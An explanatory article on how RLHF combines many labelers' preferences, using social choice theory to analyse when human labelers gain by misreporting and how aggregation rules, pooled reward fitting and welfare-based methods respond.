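# Strategyproof aggregation of many people's feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback

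## How many people's labels become one policy, and what it means to label strategically

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare pairs of responses, a developer fits a model that predicts their choices, and the system learns to produce responses that the model scores highly. RLHF suits goals that are hard to write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a good tone. Early work applied it mostly to control problems and games, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

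Developers collect these judgments from many people, who disagree with one another. Some rule, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately, turns their labels into a single system. Researchers who study strategyproof aggregation look for rules under which nobody gains by labeling dishonestly. They borrow from social choice theory, the branch of economics concerned with voting, whose main theorems about dishonest ballots date from the 1970s and 1980s.

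### From comparisons to a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, labelers read a prompt with two or more candidate responses and mark which is better. Some interfaces offer a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers commonly reduce the grade to one bit, A or B. The developer then uses these bits to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Third, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from the starting model, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. The trained system's policy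 is its rule for choosing a response to each prompt.

RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, and AI systems supply much of the feedback that people once gave. But Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Professional workforces produce most of this data under long written instructions. Lambert lists as open questions whether these labelers follow the instructions or their own values, and whether developers should treat disagreement between labelers as noise or as a signal. If it is noise, there is one right answer and more labels will uncover it. Strategyproof aggregation instead assumes that labelers want different things and that each would like the policy to reflect their own preferences.

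### Rewards and labels

Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how rewards produce labels. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. If a labeler's reward for response A is r(A) and for response B is r(B), then

P(labeler marks A as better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The probability that a labeler marks A as better than B depends only on the difference between their rewards. With equal rewards, it is one half. With a difference of 0.4 in A's favor, it is 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or about 0.60, so a labeler who mildly prefers A will still mark B as better in roughly four comparisons out of ten. With a difference of 4, it is about 0.98. The larger the difference, the more consistently the labeler marks the option with the higher reward as better.

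The developer infers rewards from the labels by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. This is done by minimizing the average of −log P over all the labels. Suppose a candidate reward function puts A ahead of B by 0.4. A label for A then adds 0.51 to the sum and a label for B adds 0.91. The fitting procedure adjusts the rewards until no change lowers the sum.

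Most reward models consist of a language model with a small extra layer on top. The language model converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, and the extra layer computes a weighted sum of them. Theorists usually keep the extra layer and treat the language model as fixed. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume a known feature map φ, shared by all labelers, that describes each response as a list of d numbers. Labeler i has a reward parameter θᵢ, a list of d weights whose length as a vector is bounded. The reward is the inner product θᵢ·φ, which is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Because φ is shared, labelers can differ only in their weights.

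This is a simplification, because a company that fits a reward model normally retrains the underlying language model too, so the features change with the labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues name non-linear rewards as a topic for future work.

### Utility and welfare

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a test result, and we describe each answer by two features, detail and reassurance. Answer A has features (0.8, 0.2) and answer B has (0.4, 0.6). Ruth cares only about detail, Omar cares only about reassurance, and Piet cares about both.

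| Labeler | Reward parameter θ | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Omar | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Piet | (0.5, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average | (0.5, 0.67) | 0.53 | 0.60 |

A labeler's utility from a policy is the average reward it brings them, taken over the prompts it will receive and any randomness in its answers. Social welfare is the average of these utilities over the k labelers. Always giving answer B yields welfare of 0.60, the best available here, while always giving A yields 0.53. The suboptimality of always giving A, measured in units of reward, is the shortfall from the best welfare, 0.60 − 0.53 = 0.07. Its approximation ratio, which has no units, is its welfare divided by the best, 0.53 / 0.60, or about 0.89. An optimal policy has a suboptimality of zero and a ratio of one.

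Welfare here covers only the labelers. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the labelers represent the population the developer wants to serve, which is a strong assumption about a paid workforce. Adding up rewards also assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same for every labeler.

The average row of the table can also be computed by first averaging the three reward parameters, which gives (0.5, 0.67), and then scoring each answer with those weights. The scores are again 0.53 and 0.60 because rewards are linear. For the same reason, the policy that maximizes welfare is always the best policy for the mean reward parameter.

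### Misreporting

Suppose the developer recovers each labeler's reward parameter accurately and then picks the answer with the highest welfare. If Ruth labels honestly, the chatbot gives answer B, and she gets a utility of 0.4 instead of the 0.8 she would get from answer A. If she labels as though her parameter were (2, 0), the average becomes (0.83, 0.67), A scores 0.80 against 0.73 for B, and the chatbot gives answer A. Her utility doubles, while true welfare drops from 0.60 to 0.53. Her strategy is hard to detect from her labels, because she marks A as better on this pair about 69% of the time, compared with 60% under honest labeling.

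This is misreporting in the sense of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Each labeler receives a fixed set of n comparisons and has no say in which ones. An honest labeler's labels are random draws from the BTL model with the true parameter θᵢ. A dishonest one picks some other parameter θ̃ᵢ, and the labels are random draws from the BTL model with that parameter instead. A rule is strategyproof if, for every labeler i, every false parameter θ̃ᵢ and every possible set of labels from the other labelers,

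expected utility of i when labeling with θᵢ ≥ expected utility of i when labeling with θ̃ᵢ.

Both sides use the true θᵢ to measure utility, and the expectation is over the randomness in i's own labels. Economists call this property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Because it holds whatever the other labelers do, an honest labeler need not guess their behavior. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) point out in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that, in voting, sincerity remains the best course even for someone whose beliefs about the others are wrong.

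A rule is ε-strategyproof if no labeler can gain more than ε by misreporting, which means the inequality holds after subtracting ε from its right-hand side. Ruth gained 0.4, so the rule in the example is not ε-strategyproof for any ε below 0.4.

A labeler who misreports has to commit to a false parameter before drawing any labels, although real people choose label by label. Kleine Buening and colleagues considered letting labelers flip individual labels after the draw, but decided against it because that would mix up manipulation with the correction of noise. Suppose a labeler prefers A to B by 0.4 and compares them ten times. The model predicts about six labels for A, but chance might produce four. By flipping two of the B labels to A, the labeler would improve the developer's estimate and probably get a better policy, without deceiving anyone about their preferences. If such flips counted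 as manipulation, a rule could fail the strategyproofness test even with a single labeler and no conflict of interest.

Committing in advance reduces this problem but does not fully remove it. A sole labeler could still gain by exaggerating, because a larger reward parameter makes the labels more consistent and the developer less likely to pick the wrong answer by chance. This advantage shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. It is one reason why rules that learn from a limited number of noisy labels tend to be strategyproof only up to some ε, which bounds how much a labeler can gain by misreporting.

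The definition also leaves out some lies, because it requires every misreport to match how an honest labeler with some reward parameter would answer. For example, it would not cover a labeler who answered truthfully about cooking and falsely about politics, unless the features separated the two subjects.

### Bad labels that are not strategic

Labels can be wrong even when labelers aren't trying to steer the policy. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists annotator fatigue and strategic annotation as separate reasons that labels can differ from preferences. A tired labeler clicks at random or follows habit. Low effort is a choice about the labeler's own time, so Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model effort and truthfulness as separate parts of an annotator's strategy. A strategyproof rule gives labelers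 no reason to lie, but it doesn't fix fatigue or low effort because it doesn't give them a reason to read carefully.

Sabotage is also different from strategic labeling. Researchers who study corrupted feedback assume that an adversary has tampered with some fraction of the data, and they look for training methods that hold up whatever the adversary wanted. A strategic labeler like Ruth wants something from the policy, so she will label honestly if honesty serves her best. Incentives are useful for that reason, though they don't work on someone whose only aim is damage.

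Some researchers pay labelers according to rules that make honesty profitable, often by extending auction designs. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications and study how well the aggregation rule can encourage honesty without them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' case of labelers who skew their answers to promote narratives they favor is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often real labelers behave like Ruth. A contractor paid by the hour may not care what the finished chatbot says. Strategic labeling is a greater concern where the people giving feedback have a stake in the product, or where a developer invites the public to shape a system's behavior on contested subjects. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, count robustness to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems of learned aggregation rules.

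### Two results from voting theory

Voting theorists had already worked out when a voting rule can give people no reason to vote dishonestly. With two options, majority rule is enough, because voting for the option one likes less can only help it win.

Adding a third option can give a voter a reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose five people each vote for A, B or C, with ties going to the earlier letter. Two vote for A and two for B. The fifth ranks C first, B second and A last. If the fifth voter honestly votes for C, A and B tie, and A wins. If the fifth votes for B instead, B wins, which that voter prefers. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance is open to strategic voting. The usual form of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that accept any ranking of three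 or more options and allow each option to win. The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorial, meaning that they always choose one fixed voter's favorite.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons of two responses at a time, but all the labels together select one policy from a vast number of possible ones, so the easy two-option case does not apply. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to derive an upper limit on the welfare that any strategyproof rule can guarantee.

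The theorem depends on voters being free to hold any ranking of the options. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied voters whose rankings are restricted to what economists call single-peaked preferences. The options lie on a line, and each person has a favorite point, their peak, with options getting worse the further they are from it in either direction.

Suppose three people must agree on a length for a chatbot's answers, and their preferred lengths are 100, 150 and 350 words. The mean is 200, but the person who wants 350 can raise it to 350 by claiming to want 800 ((100 + 150 + 800) / 3 = 350). The median is 150, and claiming 800 doesn't change it because 150 is still the middle value. Claiming 120 lowers the median to 120, which is even further from 350. Similarly, the person who wants 100 can't change the median by reporting 0, and would raise it to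 200 by reporting 200. The third person already has the length they want. Anyone who wants a different median can change it only by reporting a length on the other side of it, which moves it further from the length they want.

Moulin also showed that only one family of rules for single-peaked preferences is strategyproof, treats all voters alike and never picks an outcome when everyone would prefer another. Each rule in the family takes the median of the voters' peaks and some fixed ballots, which the designer adds in advance and which are always fewer than the voters. In the example, adding two fixed ballots at zero makes the outcome 100, the median of 0, 0, 100, 150 and 350. This rule always picks the shortest length anyone asked for, and nobody can manipulate it either.

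The two theorems are compatible because Moulin's covers only single-peaked preferences, which exclude some rankings. For example, it excludes a person who likes 100 words best, 350 second and 150 least, while Gibbard's theorem assumes that such rankings are possible.

Labelers with linear rewards don't quite fit either setting. The policy with the highest welfare is the one that suits the mean reward parameter, and a single labeler can move the mean by exaggerating, as Ruth did. An obvious repair is to use a median of the reward parameters instead, but Moulin's proof covers only one dimension, and a reward parameter may have thousands. He called the extension to two a difficult goal. Reward parameters also differ from peaks. A person whose peak is 150 words wants 150 words, while Ruth, whose weight on detail is 1, wants as much detail as she can get.

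## One reward model fitted to everyone's labels

In standard RLHF, the developer puts all the labels into one dataset, without recording who gave which, and fits a single reward model to it by maximum likelihood. This never estimates each labeler's own reward parameter, so there are no individual parameters to average or take the median of. Pooled fitting combines people's preferences like a voting rule, although nobody designed it as one, and researchers have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether it encourages dishonesty. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, concluded that labelers can gain by misreporting. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, proved that pooled fitting is strategyproof when labelers answer without noise.

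Both conclusions are correct because they concern different systems built on the same reward model. One system always gives the response with the highest fitted reward. The other samples its responses, so a higher reward only makes a response more likely.

### From pooled labels to a Borda count

The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, voters prefer it to the other options.

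Suppose labelers compare three responses to one prompt, and 60% of them rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, while 40% rank them B, A, C. For now, each labeler always marks the response they rank higher, and all three pairs come up equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, so its Borda count is (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8. B's is (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7, and C's is zero.

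Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to pooled labels under the BTL model ranks responses in exactly this order. To see why, write σ(x) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^−x), r(a) for the fitted reward of response a, and p(a, c) for the share of labels that favor a when labelers compare it with c. Maximum likelihood keeps adjusting r(a) until no small change makes the labels more probable, which happens when

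Σ over the other responses c of [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0.

The first term inside the brackets is the share of comparisons with c that the fitted model predicts a will win, and p(a, c) is the share a actually won. The equation requires each response's predicted total wins to match its actual total, though the predictions for individual pairings may be wrong. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short way to finish the proof. If we count each response as winning half of its comparisons with itself, the predicted share of wins for a response a is the average of σ(r(a) − r(c)) over all responses c. This average is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

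Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments and note that later authors rediscovered it several times.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward for each response that the developer can adjust independently. (In the example, nobody ever prefers C, so the fit keeps improving as C's reward falls without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps them finite without changing the ranking.)

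Real reward models don't satisfy the last of these conditions, because they compute every reward from shared features. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give a simple case with one feature, whose value is 0 for the first response, 1 for the second and 2 for the third. A reward that is a multiple of this feature can rank the responses in ascending or descending order, but it can never put the middle one first. It can't produce four of the six possible rankings, and the Borda ranking may be one of those four. Earlier work that Nasipuri and colleagues build on found that, with linear rewards, pooled fitting can score a response that every labeler prefers below the alternative, which a true Borda count never does. The Borda result is best read as describing a very flexible reward model with plenty of data.

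### Burying the main rival

The 40% want B to win. They can't improve B's record against C, which is already perfect, or against A, because they already mark B as better than A every time. But they can worsen A's record by falsely marking C as better than A, which voting theorists call burying.

| Response | Borda count, honest labels | Borda count, 40% report B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
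| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.2 |

A now wins only 60% of its comparisons with C, so its count falls to 0.6. B now has the highest count, even though it gained no labels. A system that always gives the highest-reward response switches from A to B.

Burying changes the outcome when the group makes up between one third and one half of the labelers. If the group's share is g, burying leaves A with a count of 1 − g and B with (1 + g) / 2, so B wins when g is above one third. With honest labels, B wins only when g is above one half.

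The threshold falls as the number of responses grows. Suppose there are K responses and everyone agrees that A and B are the best two, but the majority prefers A and a group making up a share g of labelers prefers B. If the group puts A last, A wins a share 1 − g of its comparisons with every other response. B wins a share g of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with the other K − 2 responses, so its average share is (g + K − 2) / (K − 1). This is larger than 1 − g whenever g is above 1/K. With ten responses, a group of 11% can beat a majority of 89%. The calculation assumes that labelers compare every pair and that each response has its own reward, so it doesn't predict the threshold for a real reward model. But it suggests that burying is easier when there are many possible responses, as there normally are for a language model.

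Strategyproofness concerns a single labeler, and the Borda count fails that test too. Suppose three labelers put A first and two put B first. If one of the two falsely ranks A last instead of second, A's count drops from 0.8 to 0.7 and it ties with B. If the developer breaks ties with a coin flip, that labeler has raised B's chance of winning from zero to one half.

The majority can retaliate by burying B. If the 60% report A, C, B, then A wins again with a count of 0.6, but C gets 0.5 and B gets 0.4. The reward model therefore ranks the response that everyone likes least above one that everyone considers good.

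Siththaranjan and colleagues argued from social choice theory rather than from a worked case like this one. Comparisons from many annotators act as votes, and the fitted reward ranks responses as a Borda count would. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can give voters a reason to misreport. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem already implied this, since the Borda count is not dictatorial, but the Borda result also shows what the dishonest labels look like. Some are on pairs that don't contain the response the labeler wants to promote, and in larger cases some are on pairs that contain neither that response nor its main rival.

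According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting. This changes the aggregation rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win. Burying fails under this rule in the example, because A still beats C by 60 to 40. But by the same theorem, the rule can be manipulated in other cases.

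The best evidence on real votes comes from public leaderboards of language models. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models by fitting a BTL model to everyone's votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took more than 100,000 human votes from one such site, LMArena, and simulated a manipulator who adds up to 10,000 more to promote a chosen model. The manipulator voted on random pairs of models, many of which did not include the chosen one, and worked out for each pair which vote would help the chosen model most. This raised models by up to 20 places in a ranking of 55, and 23 of them rose by more than ten. A simpler strategy, voting for the chosen model whenever it appeared and otherwise for the worse of the two, raised models by up to 15 places. Gains of two or three places required fewer than 2,000 added votes.

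These figures show how sensitive a pooled BTL ranking is to votes on apparently irrelevant pairs, but not how far labelers could steer a trained chatbot. A leaderboard has a few dozen fixed competitors, each with its own score, which is close to what the Borda theorem assumes. Someone manipulating a leaderboard also has to guess which anonymous models are competing. Fleisig and colleagues could identify open-weight models from their answers with over 80% precision, but did much worse with proprietary ones. An RLHF labeler can read both responses and wants particular kinds of answer to win rather than a particular company's model, so they don't need to identify the models.

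### The welfare cost of always choosing the top response

Even with honest labels, the Borda winner can have much lower welfare than the best response. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, but a minority need the information badly. Pooled labels record which response each user prefers but not how strongly, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

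They also give a numerical example with three responses.

| Share of labelers | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A has by far the highest welfare, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But A wins only 60% of its comparisons, for a Borda count of 0.60, while B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 90% of those with C, for an average of 0.65. Always giving B has an approximation ratio of 2.8 / 6, or about 0.47. The Borda count favors responses that are acceptable to nearly everyone, and here it ranks B, which is mildly acceptable, above A, which most people love.

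No way of fitting the same labels would solve the problem in general. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the labelers and −1 to the rest. Now suppose B is instead worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest. If they label without noise, the labels split evenly in both cases, but B has higher welfare in the first and A has higher welfare in the second. A developer who sees only these labels can't tell the two cases apart.

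Pooled fitting can also work well. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks responses by their average utility if labelers' deviations from that average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild technical condition holds. Random misreadings might meet these conditions, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of answer.

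Noise in the labels can help, because under the BTL model a labeler who cares more answers more consistently. Halpern and colleagues report bounds on the welfare that is still lost. The bounds apply when all rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and labelers follow the BTL model with precision η, so that they mark one response as better with probability σ(η × the difference in reward). For large η, the best achievable welfare in the worst case is at least about η times that of the Borda winner, and at most on the order of η² times. The Borda winner therefore guarantees no more than about 1/η of the best achievable welfare. Any rule that sees one anonymous comparison per labeler must lose some welfare in this setting, but the best such rule guarantees about 2/η of the best achievable welfare.

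### A system that samples its answers

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a system that chooses responses at random instead of always giving the top one. For each query z in a series, it chooses between two responses, y and y′. Let α_z = φ(y) − φ(y′) be the difference between the responses' features. A system with reward parameter θ gives y with probability σ(α_z·θ), which is the BTL formula applied to the system's choices instead of a labeler's. If the fitted rewards imply that 60% of labels should favor y, the system gives y 60% of the time.

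They summarize such a system by its impact vector,

ψ(θ) = average over queries z of (σ(α_z·θ) − ½) α_z.

A coin flip would give y half the time, so the impact vector ψ measures how much more or less of each feature the system delivers than a coin flip. Because utility is linear in the features, labeler i's gain over coin flipping is the inner product θᵢ·ψ. Two systems with the same impact vector are therefore equally good for every labeler, even if they answer individual queries differently.

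Their Proposition 4 gives the impact vector of a pooled reward model. If μ_z is the share of labels that favor y on query z, and the queries are distributed in the same way in training and in use, then

ψ(fitted θ) = average over queries z of (μ_z − ½) α_z.

The right-hand side is also the impact of picking, for each query, a random labeler from those who labeled it and giving the response that labeler would choose. So a pooled model that samples its answers gives each labeler the same expected utility as this procedure.

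With linear rewards, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ makes the average of [σ(α_z·θ) − μ_z] α_z zero, and rearranging this condition gives the proposition. The Borda result, which appears to conflict with the proposition, comes from the same condition. If every response has its own feature, the condition becomes the equation behind the Borda result, in which each response's predicted wins match its actual wins.

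In the example, after the 40% bury A, the BTL model that best fits the labels puts B's reward 0.31 above A's and C's 1.24 below A's. Its predictions for the three possible queries are quite different from the labels.

| Query | Share of labels for the first response | Chance that the fitted model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A or C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B or C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The two columns differ in every row but have the same total expected wins over the three queries: 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. A labeler's overall utility depends only on these totals.

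### Why burying fails under sampling

Suppose each of the 40% gets a utility of 2 from B, 1 from A and 0 from C, and the three queries are equally common. With honest labels, the system answers "A or B" with B 40% of the time, while a coin flip would give B 50% of the time, so they lose 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 relative to the coin flip. On "A or C" the system always gives A, for a gain of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On "B or C" it always gives B, for a gain of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Their average gain over coin flipping is 1.4/3, or about 0.47.

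If they bury A, the random-labeler procedure picks A only 60% of the time on "A or C", and their gain on that query falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Nothing else changes, so their average gain drops to 1.0/3, or 0.33. The proposition guarantees the same total for the fitted model, and the values in the last column of the table (0.08, 0.28 and 0.65) add up to 1.0, up to rounding error.

Burying A leaves B with 1.4 wins, while A falls from 1.6 to 1.2 and C rises from zero to 0.4. A system that always gives the response with the highest reward will then give B instead of A. If the system samples, the wins A loses go to C, which the 40% like least.

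Wojtowicz and colleagues generalize this in their Corollary 1. Pooled fitting followed by sampling is strategyproof when labels are deterministic, meaning that each labeler always marks the response they prefer. A label on one query changes only the chances of the responses to that query, and it always raises the chance of the response it marks. A labeler who prefers y can therefore only lose by marking y′, whatever the other labelers do. The rule is then equivalent to a vote on each query in which a response's chance of winning is its share of the votes. Ordinary fitting produces this rule as a by-product, though some designers choose such rules deliberately.

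### Exaggeration when labels are noisy

Under the BTL model, labels are probabilistic, so a person can also misreport by changing how often they pick each answer. In the earlier example, Ruth preferred the more detailed answer, A, by 0.4, so she marks it as better about 60% of the time. Suppose the system samples its answers and she supplies a share λ of the labels on "A or B". Compared with flipping a coin, labeling honestly adds λ × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04λ to her utility. Marking A every time adds λ × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2λ, five times as much.

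Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this holds for essentially any labeler whose answers are noisy. Such a labeler always gains by answering as if their true reward parameter were multiplied by a number above 1, and a larger number always helps more. No best lie exists, because perfectly consistent answers correspond to an infinitely long reward parameter.

Exaggeration is much easier than burying. To bury a rival, labelers must know which response is the main rival and be confident that the response they promote in its place won't win. Ruth can exaggerate without knowing anything about the other labelers. She might not even feel dishonest, since she does prefer A. Marking A every time counts as misreporting only because, under the BTL model, how often a person picks a response indicates how strongly they prefer it.

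Wojtowicz and colleagues limit how much she can gain by bounding the distance between the impact vectors under honest noisy labels and under deterministic labels. This distance is at most the average length of α_z multiplied by the average, over labelers, of e^(−ηm), where η is the precision of the labels and m is the smallest difference in reward that the labeler sees on any query. If ηm is 4 for everyone, the second factor is about 0.02, and pooled fitting is close to the strategyproof case. If ηm is 0.4, the factor is 0.67 and the bound is weak. A single query with nearly equal rewards is enough to weaken the bound, because it makes that labeler's m small.

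When one response is better for a labeler by g, a labeler who reports honestly at a precision of 1 loses λ × g × (1 − σ(g)) compared with always marking that response. The product g × (1 − σ(g)) peaks at about 0.28, when g is about 1.28. If k labelers contribute equally to every query, no one can gain more than 0.28/k on average by misreporting. With unlimited labels, the rule is therefore ε-strategyproof with ε = 0.28/k, so one labeler among a thousand has almost nothing to gain.

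The harm can still be large if everyone exaggerates. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer A to B by 0.4 and 40% prefer B by 4, so that B is better by 1.36 on average. With honest noisy labels, the first group marks A about 60% of the time and the second marks B about 98% of the time. Only 37% of all labels then favor A, and the system usually gives B. Its welfare is 0.18 above that of a coin flip, where the largest possible gain is 0.68. If everyone always marks their preferred response, A gets 60% of the labels, and welfare falls to 0.14 below that of a coin flip. Honest labels reflect how much people care, because people with stronger preferences mark their preferred response more often. Exaggeration removes this information, and the outcome is the same as under the deterministic labels that make the rule strategyproof.

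### How ordinary training departs from sampling

Whether burying works depends on which kind of system the developer deploys, and ordinary RLHF produces something in between. As described earlier, the optimizer maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If it succeeds completely, the resulting policy gives response y with probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(β r(y)),

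where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving y and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this policy matches the reward model's own probabilities only if β is 1 and the starting model gives every response the same probability.

A higher β makes the policy favor the response with the higher reward more strongly. With honest labels in the three-response example, A's fitted reward is 0.41 above B's. If the starting model is neutral, the policy chooses A over B 60% of the time at β = 1, in line with the labels, and 98% of the time at β = 10. Burying gives B a lead of 0.31, which at β = 10 raises its chance against A from 2% to 95%. With no penalty, the policy always gives the response with the highest reward, and Xiao and colleagues note that a 51% majority would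 then decide every answer. Stronger optimization therefore moves the system closer to the case where the Borda result applies and labelers have a reason to bury.

The policy also depends on the starting model. If the starting model gives B nine times as often as A, the policy at β = 1 chooses A over B only 14% of the time, although 60% of the labels favor A. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model's relative probabilities were very often close to 0 or 1. They suspect that response length is partly responsible, since each additional word lowers a response's probability.

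A developer who wanted the sampling system could train a model to follow it. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety in the responses, so that the ideal policy gives each response with probability proportional to e^(r(y)). Their first version made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, because the reward model had never learned to score meaningless text. A second version, which keeps the usual penalty for responses that the starting model considers very unlikely, produced normal text. This version reduced a measure of the gap between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Xiao and colleagues wanted chatbots' responses to reflect minority opinions, and did not study strategic labeling.

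Proposition 4 also requires the same mix of queries in training and in use. Suppose labelers compare all three pairs, but users only ask the system to choose between A and B. With honest labels, the system gives B 40% of the time. After the 40% group buries A, it gives B 58% of the time (see the table of fitted probabilities). Burying A hurt that group only on "A or C", a query that no longer comes up. Labelers who know that users will never raise some of the queries they compare can distort those labels without making their own results worse.

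The guarantees also require linear utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues say the guarantees are exact only when the developer keeps the features fixed and trains just the final weighted sum. If training also changes the features, or if the features leave out something people care about, the guarantees are approximate, and the researchers leave the size of the error to future work.

Finally, a chatbot writes an answer instead of choosing between two. Suppose it samples from A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^(r(y)). With honest labels, it gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. After burying, it gives A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%. For labelers with utilities of 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C, expected utility is about 1.40 in both cases. But if they value A at only 0.5, burying raises their expected utility from 1.10 to 1.21, even though the system samples and their honest labels contain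 no noise.

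## Methods that fit a separate reward for each labeler and then maximize welfare

Two methods from early 2024 keep track of who gave each label and use this information to fit several reward functions, whereas pooled fitting discards it and fits only one. They then choose the policy that maximizes an explicit measure of welfare. Both methods were designed to serve people who disagree, not to deter labelers from lying.

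### What separate rewards are for

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, worried that a single reward model would neglect minorities. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated labels for film reviews. One group, with 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the other preferred short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews but ignored brevity. In a larger test, with GPT-4 simulating the labelers, a single reward model fit to both groups' labels predicted one group's labels correctly 70% of the time when the groups were equally large. When the other group was ten times larger, accuracy fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

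In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) give an example in which pooling the labels hides a compromise. Half the labelers get rewards of 1, ½ and 0 from responses A, B and C, and the other half get 0, ½ and 1. The pooled labels split evenly on every pair, so the developer can't tell that B gives everyone ½. Average welfare is ½ for all three responses, so the developer needs both separate rewards and a welfare measure that penalizes inequality to prefer B.

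Separate rewards can also raise average welfare. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer A to B by 2, and the other 30% prefer B to A by 6. B is better by 0.4 on average, but A gets about 62% of the pooled labels, because even a labeler who prefers B by 6 can choose it at most 100% of the time. If the developer fits a separate reward for each labeler and has enough labels, it can estimate the 2 and the 6 from how consistently each person answers, and so choose B.

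### Pessimistic Social Welfare

Zhong and colleagues mainly use Nash welfare, the geometric mean of everyone's utilities, which is low if anyone's utility is near zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyze a version of the method that maximizes average utility instead, and call it Pessimistic Social Welfare.

The developer first estimates a reward parameter θ̂ᵢ for each labeler i by maximum likelihood. Zhong and colleagues fit all the labelers jointly. They assume each labeler's parameter is a combination of a few shared directions, so each person's labels help estimate the directions used for the others.

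The developer then draws a confidence set around each estimate, containing the parameters that are still plausible given the labels. The set is narrow for features that differed a lot between the responses the labeler compared, and wide for features that hardly differed. Finally, the developer scores each policy by its average utility under the least favorable parameters in these sets and picks the policy with the highest score. If z is the average feature vector that a policy produces, its score is

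average over labelers i of (θ̂ᵢ·z − Γ‖z‖ᵢ),

where Γ is the size of the confidence sets, and ‖z‖ᵢ is large when labeler i's comparisons hardly varied in the direction of z. (The formula ignores the limit on the length of reward parameters.) The subtracted term is the pessimism. It keeps the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because of features on which there is little data.

With honest labels, suboptimality shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler, provided the comparisons cover the best policy's features well. Zhong and colleagues also simulated the Nash version with 24 parties, each a person or a group, in three clusters with different preferences. Their method came closer to the best policy than pooled fitting at every sample size they tried. Pooled fitting fell well short even with thousands of comparisons per party, and giving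 every party equal weight in the pool did not fix the shortfall.

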